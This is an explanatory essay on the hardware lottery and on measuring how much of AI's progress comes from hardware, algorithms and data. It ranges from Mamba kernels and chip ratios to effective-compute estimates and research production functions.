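Mamba-2 also left most of the chip idle when writing text. At each step it reads and writes every two-byte number in its state, which moves four bytes per number. *ReplaySSM* (2026) counts about five operations per number, or 1.25 per byte moved. According to *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026), a recent Google TPU can perform 918 trillion operations per second but fetch only 1.6 trillion bytes, a ratio of 574 operations per byte. A Mamba-2 model writing text could therefore use about 0.2 percent of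 the chip's arithmetic speed. Serving many users at once doesn't help, because each text has its own state.

The imbalance between computing speed and memory speed has grown quickly. The P100s that trained the first transformers could fetch about 0.73 trillion bytes per second and perform about 13 operations per byte fetched. Part of the increase since then comes from using two-byte numbers instead of four-byte ones, but the ratio of operations to numbers fetched still rose about 22-fold.

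Mamba-3 does up to four times as many operations per step as Mamba-2 with about the same delay, because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. Its designers also changed the state update so that the model could solve the arithmetic test almost perfectly. At 1.5 billion weights, its average accuracy on language tasks was 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer's. This is a small model by current standards, and the result may not hold for much larger ones. But Lahoti and colleagues note that Nvidia, Tencent and the makers of Kimi have all built large models that combine attention with layers of this general type.

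### Designing for the chips of 2026

Storing each number in fewer bits is another way to reduce the load on memory. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so the program divides the numbers into groups and stores a scale for each group. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports up to 2.13 times the speed of 16-bit attention on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, numbers can share a scale only if they lie along the direction in which the matrix multiplication adds up its products. Training uses the same matrix in two directions, so a program usually has to make two copies, each grouped differently. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids this by giving 32 neighbouring tokens a single scale that works in both directions. Such a method is useful mainly because of how Nvidia designed the chip's instructions.

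Because of export controls, Chinese laboratories designed models for different chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The model contains many "expert" subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. To reduce traffic over the slow links, its designers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. In 2025 DeepSeek researchers also introduced a form of attention that skips most of the text in whole blocks, which GPUs handle much better than scattered words. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) describes this method's accuracy as close to that of full attention.

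The H20 has fast memory but relatively slow arithmetic, so it suits different model designs from the H800. If laboratories in different countries keep designing for different chips, they may settle on different kinds of model, which would be some evidence for Hooker's argument.

AI systems may make it easier to switch chips, because they can write the missing kernels. *AIM* (2026) describes an agent that manages a list of ideas for improving a program. In one example, the agent was trying to speed up a mathematical routine on a GPU. It had sorted 31 ideas into four groups and tested seven of them. It next chose one idea that combined its best results so far and another from an untested group. Barham and Isard would have needed this kind of optimization to give capsule networks a fair test.

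Better compilers also help. The five Mamba-2 models in the TPU test also ran on an Nvidia GPU from the same source code. But agents can learn from far more public code for Nvidia's chips than for a new competitor's, so at first they could strengthen Nvidia's position. A kernel also can't make a chip's memory faster.

### Do ideas follow hardware, or hardware ideas?

The obvious objection to Hooker is that companies design chips for ideas that already work. Google built its first TPU for neural networks that more than a billion people were using. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) reported that it did 30 to 80 times better than general-purpose computers on that work. On this view, neural networks succeeded before companies designed chips for them, so the hardware was not the reason for their success.

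Attention has changed Nvidia's chips in the same way. Softmax requires an exponential for every score, and Blackwell's matrix units improved much more than the units that calculate exponentials. According to *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), the matrix multiplications and the exponentials in one block of attention each take 2,048 clock cycles. Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponentials in Blackwell Ultra, the next version. The later Rubin chip calculates them two to four times as fast as Blackwell, depending on the number format, according to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). Chip designers have also worked on Mamba, and *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several designs made for it.

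Hooker accepted much of this, and wrote that hardware was in many ways "catching up" with research. Both accounts can be true if an idea has to succeed on existing chips before anyone will build better ones for it. Neural networks succeeded on graphics cards made for games. Mamba's designers had to rework the recurrent network for GPUs before other engineers had a reason to design chips for it. Researchers can therefore settle on ideas that work well enough on today's machines and miss one that would work much better on a machine nobody has built.

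Fitting the available hardware is also an advantage. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that successful methods can scale because they match their hardware well, and that engineers should design the two together. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, the transformer was the better choice in 2017, even if a recurrent network might have done better on a chip that did not exist. The hardware lottery matters more to a sponsor deciding which chips or neglected ideas to support for the next ten years.

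### How to tell a lottery from a fair contest

The claim that a failed idea only lacked the right hardware is hard to disprove. A useful test would be to run the competing ideas on several kinds of chip, with equally good kernels on each, and compare their quality both for the same cost and for the same amount of arithmetic. If the winner changes with the chip, hardware determined which idea won. If an idea loses on every chip and also needs more arithmetic for the same quality, it is probably the worse idea.

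Sparse networks come closest to having had such a test, and the results are mixed. Lu and colleagues report that a Llama model with 13 billion weights has a perplexity of 5.95 after the better of two methods removes half of them. The ordinary 7-billion model has about as many non-zero weights and a better (lower) perplexity of 5.47. Even on a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead, the pruned model would therefore not be the better choice. At least when a good smaller model is available, the problem with this way of removing weights after training is the method itself rather than the hardware.

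Training a network with many weights set to zero from the start may work better. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this usually saves no time on GPUs, because the program multiplies by the zeros anyway. But Cerebras makes a chip that can skip zeros even when they are irregularly placed. Other researchers used it to train a 7-billion-weight Llama model with 70 percent of its weights at zero, and came close to the theoretical speedup. The model kept only about 92 percent of the original's accuracy.

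*Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) cites a clearer reversal, in which a sparse network on a single core of an ordinary processor ran faster and used less energy than its dense equivalent on a GPU. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input and is much simpler than a language model. Even so, the GPU would normally be much faster, so this is the kind of result we would expect from a hardware lottery.

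The case of recurrent networks is harder to judge. Mamba-3's result suggests that researchers gave up on step-by-step processing partly because the old designs trained slowly on GPUs. But Mamba-3 has a simpler state update and uses years of later ideas, so its success doesn't show that the recurrent networks of 2017 would have beaten the transformer on other chips. Rerunning the comparison on different chips now wouldn't be fair either, because thousands of people have spent nine years improving the transformer and its old competitors haven't had the same attention.

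## How much of AI's progress comes from hardware

The transformer beat recurrent networks partly because it could keep a GPU busy. Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, sees the same pattern in most of AI's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, such as search and learning, win in the long run, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper.

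In Sutton's account, researchers build what they know about a subject into their program. This helps at first, but progress later stalls because the hand-built knowledge complicates the program and makes it less able to use a faster computer. Someone else then succeeds with a simpler method and much more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Go researchers put great effort into avoiding search, but that effort proved irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.

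Sutton complained that most researchers had worked as if their computing power would stay constant. If Moravec was right, a typical researcher's computing power did stay roughly constant from the mid-1960s to 1990. A researcher who expected to still have one MIPS the next year had good reason to rely on hand-built knowledge. Sutton also simplified the history of speech recognition when he said that statistical methods had won DARPA's competition in the 1970s. Harpy, which met the competition's targets in 1976, relied on a hand-written grammar, and statistical methods took over only later.

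Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved their ingenuity somewhere else. His main example was the convolutional network. Its designers know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they make the network use the same weights across the whole picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation. Brooks also counted the labels people attach to training pictures as built-in knowledge.

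He thought networks still lacked some knowledge they needed. One network misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour a camera records depends on more than the colour of the object, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of training pictures.

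Brooks also objected to how much money and power AI systems needed. Only very large companies could afford the largest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He wanted researchers to consider the "total cost of any solution", including the human work. He was right that universities would struggle to pay for large models. But he also cited computer designers who thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening towards twenty years. AI chips did not slow down in this way, and the performance of Nvidia's leading ones doubled about every 14 months between 2016 and 2025.

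The two men agree more than their titles suggest. A convolutional layer is a human design that also gets more out of each calculation. Their examples can't show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the computer.

### Measuring the effect in other fields

In 2013 Katja Grace, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared progress in algorithms and hardware in six fields, including board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. By that estimate, hardware would account for half to two-thirds of the progress.

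Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field they fitted a line of the form:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The value b is the gain that goes with ten times the computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

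| Field | Observations | Gain with 10 times the computing power | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

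The lines imply that steady gains require exponential growth in computing power. A chess program that gains 242 points from a computer ten times as fast needs one a hundred times as fast to gain 484. That growth is affordable only while computing keeps getting cheaper or budgets keep rising.

The chess figure agrees well with Ken Thompson's older matches between versions of Belle, which imply a gain of about 257 points for ten times the speed. Weather forecasters may run a similar test before asking for a faster computer, letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Neil Thompson and colleagues used such experiments to argue that computing power causes the improvement and doesn't just accompany it.

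Even so, the percentages in the last column don't show how to divide the credit. Suppose faster computers add 50 rating points a year and better methods add 50 more. Performance then rises 100 points a year, exactly in step with computing power. The line explains 100 percent of the variation, although faster computers produced only half of the gain. The protein figure is especially weak because only five of the systems in about 200 papers had usable figures for computing power. For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed the trend over time because companies drill the easy wells first. The 85 percent therefore applies only to the variation that remained.

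Running a new program on an old computer is a more direct test. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz 486 computer from 1994. That machine would have run at 100 MIPS at most, assuming one instruction per clock tick. Deep Blue's search was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, so better software made up for at least a 30,000-fold difference in computing power. At 242 points for each factor of ten, that difference corresponds to more than 1,000 rating points.

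Old chess programs also play much better on modern hardware, so whichever factor an experimenter changes, hardware or software, appears to have a large effect. The modern program's developers could test their ideas on modern computers, so faster hardware probably contributed to the 30,000-fold improvement in software too.

### Effective compute

For neural networks, researchers usually express better methods as a saving in training compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency is ten times higher. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined measure:

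effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to fix a target and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports this measurement for AlexNet's accuracy on photographs. By 2019, researchers could match that accuracy with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, 44 times less compute than in 2012. If computing per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have improved only elevenfold in that time.

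Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate of a 44-fold efficiency gain might greatly understate the progress. They measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was already possible in 2012, so the estimate leaves out the earlier progress that made it possible. Measuring how much compute a much older method would need to match AlexNet might have given an astronomical number without much meaning.

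Language models differ too much in size and training text for such a simple comparison, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It resembles the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss, except that a given number of weights and tokens counts for more each year as methods improve. They estimated that efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over roughly a decade to 2023.

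For a model trained in 2023 with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this gives:

1.3 × 10²² × 22,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A laboratory using the methods of 2012 would therefore have needed 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an equally good model, more than half of what Grok 4 took. Over the same decade, the training compute of leading models grew about ten-million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 220-billion-fold, and the share due to better methods was:

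log 22,000 ÷ log 220 billion ≈ 38 percent

This share does not depend much on the exact estimate. Whitfill (2025) later suggested that the estimate of 22,000 might be about ten times too high, because newer models also tend to be larger. Dividing it by ten lowers the share only to 32 percent.

### Methods that need a large computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplied together, the separate savings implied that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the usual recurrent network before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the improvements'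 effects partly overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for better training text, better ways of splitting it into tokens and networks of "experts" raised the total gain to about 76-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by training larger networks. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The same invention therefore saves a larger proportion of the compute in a larger training run. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to compute^(−α) with the old method and compute^(−β) with the new one, then:

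efficiency gain = constant × compute^(β/α − 1)

If β equals α, the gain is the same at every size. If β is 15 percent larger than α, the same invention yields four times the gain when a laboratory increases its compute 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that size, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the change to transformers, 3.7-fold from DeepMind's discovery that models needed more text for their size, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose value depends on size, account for 88 percent of the gain they could explain.

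By one estimate, a decade of better methods brought a gain of perhaps 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what AlexNet took. Hardware that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in a decade. So a university group training small networks may have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms. A large company gained far more from the algorithms because it could pay for large runs.

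These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as DeepMind's Gopher. LSTMs might also have done better if people had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on transformers. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. But their data came from models that people chose to publish, and hardly anyone trained an LSTM at the scale of 2023 models, so it could easily have missed a gap that appears only at that scale.

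The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts networks. The efficiency of these networks rises about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the first trend could predict rapid progress in algorithms even if nobody invents a new one.

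Most of these estimates count training text as part of "algorithms". In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of text and model design by training many combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold, as measured by ten fairly easy tests. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

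Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They thought its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training from breaking down or by saving memory, as FlashAttention does. In an efficiency calculation, the benefit of such work shows up as a gain from compute. Some of the benefit of compute likewise shows up as a gain from data, because the makers of recent text collections use compute to train another program that picks out useful pages.

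### Why the shares don't add up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for algorithms that need a large computer. In the usual model, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100. Doubling both raises it to 400, but how much of the gain is credited to each depends on which one doubles first.

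| Order | After the first doubling | After the second doubling | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms first | 100 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Compute first | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 |

Hardware has no single true share of AI's progress, because correct calculations give different shares depending on whether algorithms or compute improve first. If algorithms improve first, they have no effect until computers are powerful enough to use them, so all the progress is attributed to compute. If compute grows first, two-thirds of the progress is attributed to algorithms.

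Real algorithms are less extreme than this formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large computers because they expected to have them. If their compute had stayed fixed, they might have found methods that suited smaller machines, the kind McCarthy hoped for in 1976. Gundlach's results could not show how good those methods would have been.

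### The latest models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates that software progress is about sixfold a year, much faster than the earlier studies found. They combined many tests into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI explains that they compared each leading model's position on the scale with its training compute to estimate how much of the rise came from better software. This approach includes improvements after pretraining that the loss doesn't measure, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training is worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run.

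The growth in training compute also has to be divided between computing per dollar and spending. Epoch AI's yearly growth rates are 1.49-fold for computing per dollar and 3.5-fold for spending. Taking logarithms of these rates gives the following shares of the growth in effective compute.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Cheaper computing | Higher spending | Better methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
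| Gundlach and colleagues: 2.1-fold a year | 17% | 52% | 31% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024): 2.8-fold a year | 15% | 47% | 39% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: 6-fold a year | 12% | 36% | 52% |

The shares are rough, because the rates cover different years and the order of improvements matters too. By this estimate, cheaper computing directly accounted for less than a fifth of recent growth. Its share was larger in earlier decades, when budgets grew more slowly or shrank.

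Kaplan went further than any of these estimates for the recent past, writing in a December 2026 article for Anthropic that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a lower pretraining loss. These differences in score came largely from reinforcement learning.

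Kaplan's claim is consistent with the compute estimates for the Claude models of 2026, most of which were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If these models improved without larger training runs, the improvement must have come from something else. Other companies may be in a similar position. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. This is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

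This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is already thousands of times larger than the one in their 2023 calculation, so a laboratory can use methods that work only at large scale without making its runs larger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a laboratory needs it for experiments, reinforcement learning and making artificial training text. Anthropic's spending supports his view. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP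 costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but the final training run is still a poor measure of the computing needed to develop a model.

### Researchers and their computers

Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Some methods also prove useful only at large scale, so a laboratory with small computers may test a good idea and reject it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect a shortage of compute to slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Moravec similarly complained that he could not try many of his ideas for the cart because each trial took hours.

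In 1998 Hanson had asked Moravec for a production function for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used one that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had proposed for a modern AI company:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling only labour, which includes the work of AI agents, makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling only compute makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

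Applied to Moravec's model, the formula supports his reluctance to dismiss researchers. If his programme kept only ten of its 1,000 researchers and raised its yearly spending on computers from $100 million to $199 million, progress would be:

(1/100)^0.55 × 1.99^0.45 ≈ 0.11

It would fall to about 11 percent of its previous rate. Under this formula, the best split is 55 percent of the budget for people and 45 percent for computers, close to Moravec's 50-50.

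But the formula counts only the total amount of compute. It treats a thousand small computers as equal to one computer a thousand times as fast, and much of the argument between Hanson and Moravec was about whether that is true. Moravec could not use a slow computer in place of a fast one when he wanted to take pictures more often from a moving cart. The exponents are also guesses about companies in the 2020s, and a field where each trial takes days may gain more from faster machines.

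Tadepalli wanted to correct an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had concluded that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

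Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for their experiments. If labour and research compute both double, labour accounts for only 55 percent of the acceleration. Because AI supplied only part of the increase in labour, Tadepalli put its share of the acceleration at under half. But the company would have bought some of the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, so that compute's contribution could be credited indirectly to AI.

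A similar calculation bears on whether AI could keep improving its own software rapidly without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that forecasters often use the ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above one, each improvement in AI researchers brings the next one sooner. If it is below one, progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

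Past growth in training compute may have made efficiency gains look larger than they would be with fixed hardware. Davidson illustrated this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, they match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes them 2.5 times as efficient.

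Davidson thought this effect was small, because he guessed that companies compare their methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. But in his example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. An apparent r of 1.2 would really be about 0.9, which changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the results of such tests, since nobody outside them can tell how large the correction is.
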